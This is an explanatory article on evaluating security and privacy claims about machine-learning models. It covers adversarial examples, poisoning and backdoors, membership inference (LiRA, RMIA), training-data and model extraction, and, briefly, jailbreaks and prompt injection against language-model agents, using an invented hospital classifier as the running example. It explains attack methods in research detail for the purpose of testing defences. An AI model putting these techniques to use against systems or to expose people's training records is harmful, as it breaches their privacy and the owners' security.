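# Testing security and privacy claims about machine-learning models

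## Three ways a machine-learning model fails under attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Attackers have three main goals. The first is to make a model give wrong answers, so that its users can't rely on it. The second is to find out from its answers what data it was trained on, so that the people behind the data lose their privacy. The third is to copy the model, so that its owner loses a secret.

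Suppose a hospital trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) on 50,000 patient chest X-rays. Doctors elsewhere send the classifier an X-ray over the internet, and it returns a probability for each class, such as 0.91 for pneumonia and 0.09 for no finding.

### Training, loss and gradients

Most models are functions $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input (for an X-ray, the brightness of every pixel) and $\theta$ is a very long list of adjustable constants called parameters. During training, the developer searches for parameters that work by running labelled examples through the model and computing a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. One common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. If the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.91, the loss is about 0.09; if it gives a probability of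 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises or falls when that parameter increases slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The developer then freezes the parameters and measures accuracy on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. A query consists of sending the finished model an input and reading its output.

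Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker can reverse the same procedure by leaving the parameters fixed, taking the gradient with respect to the input, and changing the input to increase the loss. The attacker needs either white-box access, which means being able to see the parameters and gradients, or a substitute model that behaves similarly. The invented hospital's customers have black-box access, which means they see only outputs.

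### Wrong answers, leaked records, copied models

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ with $m$ pixels and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

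$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the label the model predicts, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, recognised the original pictures correctly but labelled them as ostriches after the search had altered them in ways that a person can hardly see.

Random noise does far less damage than changes crafted to fool the model. On images of handwritten digits, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. So a hospital that tests its classifier on grainy X-rays learns little about how it would handle an X-ray that someone has edited to hide pneumonia.

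Many researchers define adversarial examples as inputs with small changes, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines them this way. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to stop when the file is barely classified as benign, and will push the score as far in that direction as the file format allows. The wider definition is therefore the right one for a security test. Keeping changes small is a convenient way to ensure that the true label stays the same, but some attackers can ensure this in other ways.

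Training-data leakage comes in two forms. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. This can reveal sensitive information when the training records have something in common. If the invented hospital had trained only on patients with tuberculosis, an attacker who learned that a patient's X-ray was in the set would also learn the patient's diagnosis. Models often respond differently to records they trained on, and in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built a second model to recognise the difference. To get examples for it, they trained shadow models, which are imitations of the target whose training records they knew. Membership inference reached over 70% accuracy on Texas hospital-discharge records. On retail purchases, median accuracy was 94% for models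 from Google's training service and 74% for models from Amazon's, so leakage depended heavily on how the service trained its models.

A model can also reveal things about people without leaking its training data. Suppose a classifier trained on a hospital's X-rays learns a real link between a visible feature and a disease. Anyone can then use that link to infer who is likely to have the disease, including people whose X-rays the hospital never had. Shokri and colleagues exclude such inferences because no useful model could avoid them. They count only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

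Training-data extraction is the second form. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes it from membership inference, which requires prior knowledge of the data point, whereas extraction retrieves the data point through queries alone. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each passage appeared in just one training document, so heavy repetition across documents cannot explain the result. GPT-2's developers had taken its training text from the public internet, which limited the harm and let the researchers check their results, but the attack does not depend on the data being public.

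Model extraction is the copying of a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The clearest case needs only school algebra. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, takes $d$ input numbers and returns the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

The secret is the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. Each query gives one linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries will almost always determine them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. They had trained the original themselves, in their own account, so this was a demonstration. A deep network for X-rays is unlikely to be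 recoverable from so few equations. Large networks are usually copied by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This normally produces a model that behaves similarly but doesn't have the exact parameters of the original.

### Poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Poisoning is tampering with the training data to change what the trained model does or reveals. It happens earlier than the attacks above and can cause any of the three kinds of failure. Most research on poisoning concerns wrong answers. The attacker may want to reduce accuracy in general, which researchers first formulated as an optimisation problem in 2012, according to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022). Or the attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only to inputs with a certain mark, so that the model classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit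 sign. Poisoning can also make a model leak more information. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which it sharply increased a model's exposure to membership inference.

No learning method can guarantee an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ if more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of its training data has been tampered with. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), restates this limit from Kearns's work. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the data. It applies to an adversary who can tamper with that share in the worst possible way. A backdoor that affects only marked inputs can work with much less tampered data.

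A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a language model to get output its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Wang and Luan group jailbreaks with poisoning because in both cases data corrupts a model's behaviour. For testing, jailbreaks and prompt injections fit better with adversarial examples, because the attacker works through the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. These attacks can still reveal a secret if the unwanted output contains one.

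### How separate lines of work became one field

Research on these attacks began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied filters that add up a weight for every word in an email. Biggio and Roli describe how a spammer can get past such a filter with a few changes that leave the email readable, by misspelling the words that count most against it and adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning was suitable for use against adversaries at all, and divided attacks into those at training time and those at test time.

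Around 2013, two groups developed gradient-based attacks while working on different problems. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), wanted to get malware past detectors. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned, and had expected a network's label for an image to change only if the object or its background visibly changed. The image result drew most of the attention. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014 and rediscover what security researchers already knew. They have a stake in the matter, but the publication dates support their complaint.

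Research on how models leak secrets grew out of separate earlier work. Shokri and colleagues describe membership inference as essentially the older statistical problem of telling whether one person's data is in a pool when only summary figures about the pool are public. Tramèr and colleagues built one of their extraction attacks on an algorithm that Lowd and Meek had devised for linear classifiers. Papernot and colleagues then found the research scattered over machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with few attempts at a common vocabulary. They put misprediction, membership inference, training-data extraction and model extraction in one table, ordered by what the attacker can see.

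### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A test set measures a model's average performance on typical inputs. Papernot and colleagues point out that machine-learning theory guarantees nothing beyond this average. A model can be wrong on nearly all rare inputs and still score close to 100%, because the test set contains almost none of them. An attacker deliberately looks for these inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes from such failures that even classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the concepts that make a label correct.

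The two kinds of test also differ in what a good result means. If the invented hospital tests a model on 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays, it can estimate how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy. Nobody can make a similar estimate for security, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the attacks that people might think of. A failed attack therefore rules out only that attack, and any other attack that succeeds would still refute the claim of security.

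In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that had a curved decision boundary. Only 0.025% of malicious files evaded it under their most aggressive attack, and they attributed this low rate to the complexity of the curve. But they had in effect designed the attack for straight boundaries. Biggio and colleagues instead used the gradient of the detector's score $g(x)$ to choose their changes. Their attack only added keywords to a file, because removing content might break it, and it looked for the additions that lowered the score the most. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. Detectors with curved boundaries took more additions but were also evaded, which, as *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes, contradicted the earlier report. Šrndić and Laskov later used the new attack themselves and confirmed that detectors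 of this sort were vulnerable.

The same experiments produced a second misleading result in the defender's favour. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors because the attack stalled. The gradient of these networks' output contains the factor $g(1-g)$, which is about 0.001 for a file with a malware score of 0.999, so the attack had almost no slope to follow and stopped where it had started. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files, many more files evaded detection. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their results would have made neural networks look like the secure choice.

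The more likely an attack was to succeed against a weak model, the stronger the evidence its failure provides that the model is robust. Failure is strong evidence if the attack breaks comparable undefended models and its designer knew exactly how the defence worked. A standard attack run with standard settings provides only weak evidence when it fails. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini changes one character in the attack code that came with a published defence, and the modified attack reduces the model's accuracy to 5%, compared with 92% without an attack.

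### Language models and agents

All of this took place on problems with clear rules. In a typical study of image classifiers, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models lack such rules. No formula defines a harmful answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and the judge makes mistakes that an attack or a defence can exploit. The attacker isn't limited to small changes. Text comes in discrete words, which makes gradients a poor guide, and people still find the worst inputs more reliably than automated searches do. Even membership in the training data is harder to define when that data covers much of the internet and the same sentence appears in many places. Carlini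 and Tramèr co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on Carlini's pessimism, but each of these difficulties is easy to verify.

If the automated attacks used for testing in 2026 are weak, their failure is even weaker evidence that a language model is secure than it once was for a PDF detector. Successful attacks can also do more harm now, because many language models work as agents that read messages, browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. A misled agent may send an email or delete a file, rather than just return a wrong label as a classifier would. After his talk, somebody asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, since it gives the attacker far fewer dimensions to work in. He thought it possible. He also said that he could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but that he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a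 language model.

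## Stating the claim: the attacker's goal, access and budget

Nobody can test the statement "our model is secure", because no result would contradict it. To make it testable, the developer has to state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget (the threat model) and define what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers write this down as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the system. The security claim is then that no attacker within the budget can win more often than a stated rate, so finding one who does would refute it.

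### Guessing whether a model trained on a record

Researchers have written many such games for privacy. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, compared them and found that small differences in the rules could change the results substantially. The basic game for membership inference goes as follows:

1. The challenger draws $n$ records from a population $\mathcal{D}$ to form a training set $S$, and trains a model $\theta$ on them.
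2. The challenger flips a fair coin $b$. If $b=0$, the challenger picks a record $z$ at random from $S$. If $b=1$, the challenger draws a new record $z$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker, who knows the population, the training algorithm and $n$, receives $\theta$ and $z$ and returns a guess $\tilde b$.

The attacker wins if $\tilde b=b$. Tossing a coin would win half the time, so the usual measure is the attacker's advantage over guessing:

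$$\mathrm{Adv}=2\Pr[\tilde b=b]-1$$

If someone without access to the model would succeed at rate $G$, the attacker's advantage is $(\Pr[\text{win}]-G)/(1-G)$. For example, when $G$ is 0.5, an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Leaving out the baseline $G$ can make a useless attack look impressive. If 90% of a hospital's patients don't smoke, an attacker who always guesses "non-smoker" is right 90% of the time but has learned nothing from the model.

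The result also depends on who chooses $z$. The game measures the risk to an average patient if the challenger draws $z$ at random, and the worst case if the attacker chooses it. The two can differ a lot, because a classifier is unlikely to get a very unusual X-ray right unless it trained on that X-ray.

The choice of non-members can also give the attacker an advantage that doesn't come from the model. Some researchers have the challenger draw non-members only from records outside $S$. If half of all draws from the population give the same record, $x_0$, that record is almost certain to be in $S$, so the challenger will almost never offer it as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" for $x_0$ and "non-member" for everything else then has an advantage of more than $1/2-1/2^n$ without looking at the model.

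### When one win implies another

Other privacy games give the attacker a different task. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and has to guess the rest, such as whether the patient smokes. In training-data extraction, which Salem and colleagues call reconstruction, the attacker knows every training record except one and must return a record $\tilde z$ that is close to the missing $z$. A training procedure passes if, for every attacker,

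$$\Pr[\ell(z,\tilde z)\le\eta]\le\gamma,$$

where $\ell$ measures how much two records differ, $\eta$ is the largest error that still counts as a success, and $\gamma$ is the success rate that the developer is willing to accept. In the game for differential privacy (a mathematical bound on how much one record can change what a training procedure outputs), the attacker chooses the whole training set except for one record, proposes two candidates for that place, and has to guess which one the challenger used.

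Salem and colleagues worked out which attacks a person can convert into which others:

| A successful attack on | gives an attack on | with an advantage of |
|---|---|---|
| attribute inference | membership inference | the same size |
| membership inference | attribute inference | $1/m$ of the original, for an attribute with $m$ possible values |
| membership inference | differential privacy | the same size |
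| extraction, with success rate $\gamma\ge 1/2$ | differential privacy | at least $\alpha(2\gamma-1)$ |
| membership inference | extraction | the original divided by the number of possible records |

Here $\alpha$ is close to 1 if two random records nearly always differ by more than $2\eta$. The last row has little practical meaning for X-rays, because there are so many possible images that the advantage is almost zero.

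If nobody can win the differential-privacy game, nobody can succeed at membership inference, attribute inference or extraction either, subject to the losses in the table. No such guarantee covers property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients from one ethnic group.

A model that resists membership inference may still allow extraction, because the extraction attacker knows all the other training records and the membership attacker doesn't. If both have this knowledge, the membership attacker can use a successful extraction attack to infer membership. Suppose the membership attacker must decide which of two candidates, $z_0$ and $z_1$, was in the training set. The attacker runs the extraction attack and picks the candidate closer to the result. This choice is always right if the candidates differ by more than $2\eta$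 and the result is within $\eta$ of the true record. An extraction attack that works 75% of the time therefore gives the membership attacker an advantage of at least 0.5. A hospital that has tested only the basic membership game, where the attacker doesn't know the other records, can't conclude that its images are safe from extraction.

### Changing a prediction and copying a model

For adversarial examples, the challenger draws an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, and the attacker returns a change $\delta$. The attacker wins if

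$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne y,$$

where $f$ is the class that the model predicts. The number $p$ determines how to measure the change. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel, with $p=2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with $p=0$ it is the number of changed pixels. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the strongest attack tried fails. An input that the model already gets wrong counts as a win for the attacker, with $\delta=0$.

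Some attackers need one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gets in only if the system mistakes them for someone with permission to enter. He also says that researchers rely on small changes to preserve the correct label because they can't pay people to label every altered image. On this reasoning, the limit on the size of the change, $\varepsilon$, should be as large as possible without changing the correct answer, even if a person would notice the change.

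The rules must also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can train on examples of the attack and, according to Goodfellow, usually wins. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the defence, and defending becomes extremely difficult. A claim to resist known attacks is therefore much weaker than a claim to resist attacks in general.

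In the copying game, the attacker sends queries to the model $h$ and returns a copy $\hat h$. How close the copy must be depends on what the attacker wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) separates a thief, who wants a copy that does the job well, from an attacker who wants to study the original and needs a copy with the same mistakes. The thief's copy can even be more accurate than the original. For the other attacker the measure is fidelity, the rate of agreement on inputs from a stated population:

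$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)\text{ and }h(x)\text{ give the same class}\big]$$

The strictest condition, which *SNIFF* (2020) restates, is that $\hat h(x)=h(x)$ for every possible input. Nobody can check every input to a large network, so *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) allows a small numerical error and a small share of exceptions. Its evaluation compares the two models on a billion inputs.

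### What the attacker sees, spends and knows

An attacker with white-box access can also run the model without limit. With black-box access, the attacker may see a probability for every class, the probabilities of the top few classes, or only the predicted class. Salem and colleagues build the query limit into the game by having the interface return the predicted class for the first $N$ queries and nothing after that.

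Papers use the common labels for these levels inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found one paper in which a white-box attacker knows the training data, another in which a white-box attacker does not, and a third that calls almost the same attacker grey-box. They recommend dropping the labels and stating, for each part of the system, what the attacker knows and whether the attacker can read, change or only query it.

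An attacker's budget should include working time and expertise as well as queries and computing power. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but it consisted of two specialists who finished on the last of the 42 days, while the person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The difference in days exaggerates the difference in labour, because the winners spent some of the time waiting to see how few queries their rivals needed.

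The usual rule for what the attacker knows comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to a model, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the attacker knows the architecture, the training method and the defence. The parameters can stay secret, as a key does, but they are harder to replace. The owner of a cipher can change a stolen key in minutes, while the owner of a stolen model has to train a new one, and retraining does not make leaked patient records private again.

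Apruzzese and colleagues defend research on attackers who know less, because such attackers are common and companies have to deal with them. That is a good reason to test against them as well, but not to leave out the informed attacker, since designs leak and attackers can guess them. Keeping the design secret may not help much against membership inference. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, who found that attackers with only query access did nearly as well as attackers with full access.

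### Three claims for an invented hospital

The invented hospital makes three claims about its X-ray classifier, all concerning the same attacker. The figures are also invented. The attacker has a customer account and may send up to 100,000 queries. They see every class probability but not the parameters. They know the architecture, the training code and all defences, and have 50,000 labelled X-rays of other patients from the same population. They can use three months of an expert's time and one rented graphics processor.

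1. Privacy: given a mixture of training X-rays and X-rays of other patients from the same population, no such attacker can identify more than 1% of the training X-rays while wrongly accusing at most 0.1% of the others.
2. Manipulation: on at least 80% of test X-rays, the classifier agrees with the radiologists' label, and no such attacker can make it disagree by changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.
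3. Copying: no such attacker can build a model that predicts the same class as the original on more than 95% of new X-rays from the same population.

A test can refute each of these claims. An attack that identified 3% of the training X-rays within the permitted error would refute the privacy claim, even if its overall accuracy were barely above 50%. The hospital chose this measure because an attacker who is certain about a few patients can harm them, even if the attack does badly on everyone else. The claim covers patients drawn at random. To promise the same protection to a patient with a rare implant, the claim would have to hold when the attacker chooses the X-ray.

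Interpreting the copying claim requires a baseline. An attacker with 50,000 labelled X-rays can train a respectable classifier without sending any queries. If that classifier already agrees with the hospital's on 93% of new X-rays, an attacker whose copy agrees on 95% has gained very little from the interface. And if 96% of patients are healthy and the hospital's classifier is nearly always right about them, a program that always answers "no finding" could come close to refuting the claim.

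### Whether real attackers follow these rules

The manipulation claim is the easiest to criticize as unrealistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match only need to keep it watchable, so they crop the picture or film a television screen. An attacker who wants to make self-driving cars crash could knock over a stop sign more easily than subtly alter it, though researchers often use the altered sign as an example.

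They also tested a defence against small changes by allowing larger ones. The best defence at the time for images of handwritten digits had survived many attacks that stayed within its size limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle. Half the time, this attack found an error within six queries, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the model.

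An attacker who may choose the input doesn't have to alter anything. If the invented hospital's classifier is right on 92% of ordinary X-rays, someone who submits real X-rays one after another will find a mistake after about a dozen tries. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a subsection of the same paper, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and how often attacks occur. In a lecture, he compares an undefended image classifier with a defended one that does worse on ordinary images. If all errors are equally harmful, the defended one is the better choice only when at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks, and few hospitals would expect that many.

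The small-change claim is still useful because anyone who may edit an X-ray freely may also make small edits, so an attack that succeeds within 4/255 refutes the wider claim too. A failed attack within that limit shows nothing about larger edits, so the hospital should add a claim about any edit that leaves the radiologists' diagnosis unchanged, and use the small-change test as a quick way to find failures. Neither claim covers a fraudster who submits another patient's X-ray. To catch that, the hospital would need to check where the image came from.

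Apruzzese and colleagues make a broader complaint about research on attacks and defences, after reviewing all 88 relevant papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% ran their tests on images, 27% never mentioned costs, and only 20% experimented on real systems. The case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues describe quite different conditions. For example, before any classifier examines a post's content, Facebook's spam protection checks whether a program is behind the post, how the account got permission to post, and whether it behaves like a spammer's account. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. A game in which the attacker queries one model and reads its answers therefore fits Facebook poorly, though it fits the hospital well, because the hospital sells those answers.

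Another case study looked at phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through about 4,600 pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and probably none required gradients. The sample may understate skilled attacks, because it would not include pages that made the detector confidently wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain how an attacker made a page.

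They conclude that threat models should include what an attack costs and what the attacker gains. This is sound advice for deciding which defence to pay for, but how often a system is attacked doesn't affect whether a claim about it is true. They themselves accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge.

### Claims about language models

The rules of the membership game are hard to apply to large language models. The challenger needs to know which records are in $S$. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model that can describe much of the plot of Harry Potter may have learned it from reviews and fan discussions without training on the book. The challenger also needs non-members from the same population. Since developers rarely publish their training data, researchers have gathered non-members afterwards, and differences between the two collections have led to misleading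 results. Researchers also cannot check an attack by retraining the model without the record, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

In the manipulation game, the attacker can make only small changes to an input, so that its correct label stays the same. This limit doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because the attacker wants output that the model should never produce for any input. An attacker who has the parameters may even retrain the model, which would be a trivial way to win against an image classifier. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. Getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user typed in reveals no meaningful weakness.

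Success is often easier to judge in prompt injection, because a tester can check whether an agent sent the email the attacker wanted. It is harder to say what the attacker controls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list attackers who can write prompts, plant text in web pages or emails, tamper with training data, supply altered software, or misuse an employee's access. They also want privacy claims to name where the data is stored. A model that has memorised nothing can still reveal a private document if the application lets it search files the user has no right to see.

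Rando and colleagues record four objections to their pessimism:

- Researchers may simply have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the developer only has to rule out certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.
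- Layers of filters and monitoring may make failures rare enough. They accept that this protects users, but warn that complicated, secretive systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They grant that this is generally true of average cases, but see little improvement in the worst case.

The objection about layers is the most persuasive for a company that only needs to reduce harm. It leads to a different kind of claim, such as "successful attacks are rare among our users", which can be true even if a determined expert breaks the system every time.

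They propose that researchers say which of two purposes a paper serves. One is to demonstrate that a real product can cause harm, which is valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. The other is scientific work, which should pick a narrow problem with fixed rules so that others can compare results and measure progress. Research on small image changes shows the risk of fixing the rules. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and others introduced this as a toy problem that was easy to measure, hoping that its solution would carry over to other threats. The best solutions trained models directly against the chosen measure, and they did not seem to carry over. A researcher who fixes the rules for a language model should therefore also test whether a defence that works under those rules still works when they change.

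## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

The hypothetical hospital claims that an attacker who wrongly flags at most 0.1% of the X-rays not used for training can identify at most 1% of those that were. Testing this claim requires a strong attack.

The simplest membership attack guesses that a record is a "member" of the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low, because training lowers the loss on the training records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some photographs are easy to classify, so a model gives them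 a low loss whether or not it trained on them.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to take account of how difficult each record is. It works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples from the population, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. The attacker queries every shadow model with the record, takes the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct label, and converts this to a score, $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
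3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the remaining scores, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
4. The attacker queries the target model, computes its score $s$, and compares how likely that score is under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

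5. If $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

The conversion in step 2 matters because the probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker therefore has to estimate only four numbers per record. This let LiRA use 400 times fewer shadow models to match an earlier attack that made no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

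Suppose that, for one of the invented hospital's X-rays, the shadow models that trained on it have a mean score of 6 and the others have a mean score of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. These means correspond to probabilities of about 0.998 and 0.88 for the correct diagnosis. The hospital's own classifier scores 5. Then

$$\Lambda=\frac{e^{-(5-6)^2/2}}{e^{-(5-2)^2/2}}=\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-4.5}}=e^4\approx 55.$$

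The score is about 55 times as likely if the hospital trained on this X-ray as if it didn't. That is strong evidence, but the score falls just short of 5.09, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Models not trained on the X-ray exceed that threshold once in a thousand times, and the ratio there is about 78. Models trained on the X-ray exceed it about 82% of the time, so the test would usually expose this patient if the hospital trained the classifier again.

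Neyman and Pearson proved that, at a given false-positive rate, no test detects more members than one that compares the exact likelihoods. LiRA uses a normal approximation to a single output, so their theorem doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

Carlini and colleagues tested their attack, LiRA, on CIFAR-10 using 256 shadow models, each of which took about six minutes to train. LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the older shadow-model attack by Shokri and colleagues identified 0.3%. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.6% for the older attack. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, LiRA identified 27.6% of members.

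A tester can use the same 256 shadow models for every record by training each model on a random half of a collection, so that every record is in about half of the training sets. An outside attacker who doesn't know in advance which records will be of interest can run an offline version, which uses only models that did not train on the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. In the hospital example, a non-member would score 5 or more about 0.13% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most 20% fewer members than the full version with the same number of shadow models.

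Reusing one collection, however, exaggerates leakage, as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows. Shadow models trained on overlapping halves of the same data resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would, so their scores vary too little. If each training set holds $N$ of the $N_+$ records in the collection, the variance due to the choice of records is multiplied by about $1-N/N_+$, which is one half in the usual design. If all the variation in the hospital example came from the choice of X-rays, the true standard deviation would be about 1.41, and the likelihood ratio would be $e^2$, or about 7, instead of 55. The real correction would be smaller, because some variation comes from randomness in training. Jälkö and colleagues estimate how much by training shadow models on two different fractions of the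 collection.

### Saving on shadow models

If one training run of the invented hospital's classifier takes eight hours, an attacker with one graphics processor and three months can train about 270 shadow models. For a larger classifier, the same attacker might manage only a few. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) for such cases. It first measures how much more confident the target is about a record $x$ than the shadow models are on average:

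$$R(x)=\frac{\text{probability of the correct label from the target}}{\text{average probability from the shadow models}}$$

It then computes the same ratio for many other records $z$ from the population, none of which the target trained on. The membership score of $x$ is the share of these records for which $R(x)/R(z)\ge\gamma$, where the attacker chooses $\gamma\ge 1$. With $\gamma=1$, an attacker who labels records as members only if they score at least 0.999 should mislabel about 0.1% of non-members. The comparison shows how large a rise in confidence is normal for unseen records, and it requires queries instead of training runs.

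RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 with a single shadow model, compared with 0.53 for the offline version of LiRA. The AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Using 127 shadow models raised RMIA's AUC only to 0.72, but it raised the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01% from 1.2% to 4.2%. RMIA therefore saves more computation for someone who wants a rough average than for someone testing a claim like the hospital's, which concerns confident accusations.

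It isn't clear that RMIA is the better attack when computing power is plentiful. With 254 shadow models, Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA identified 4.3% of members at that false-positive rate and LiRA 3.4%. But they designed RMIA, and when they ran the published code for offline LiRA, it did much worse than its designers had reported. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites a different comparison, in which LiRA found substantially more members than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A tester with enough computing power to train the shadow models should run both attacks, since they can use the same models.

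### How often an accusation is right

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if members are rare. Suppose an attack on the invented hospital finds 4% of the 50,000 training X-rays at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The number of non-members among the candidates then determines how far the attacker can trust a positive result:

| Share of candidates that are members | Members identified | Non-members accused | Accusations that are correct |
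|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 450 | 82% |
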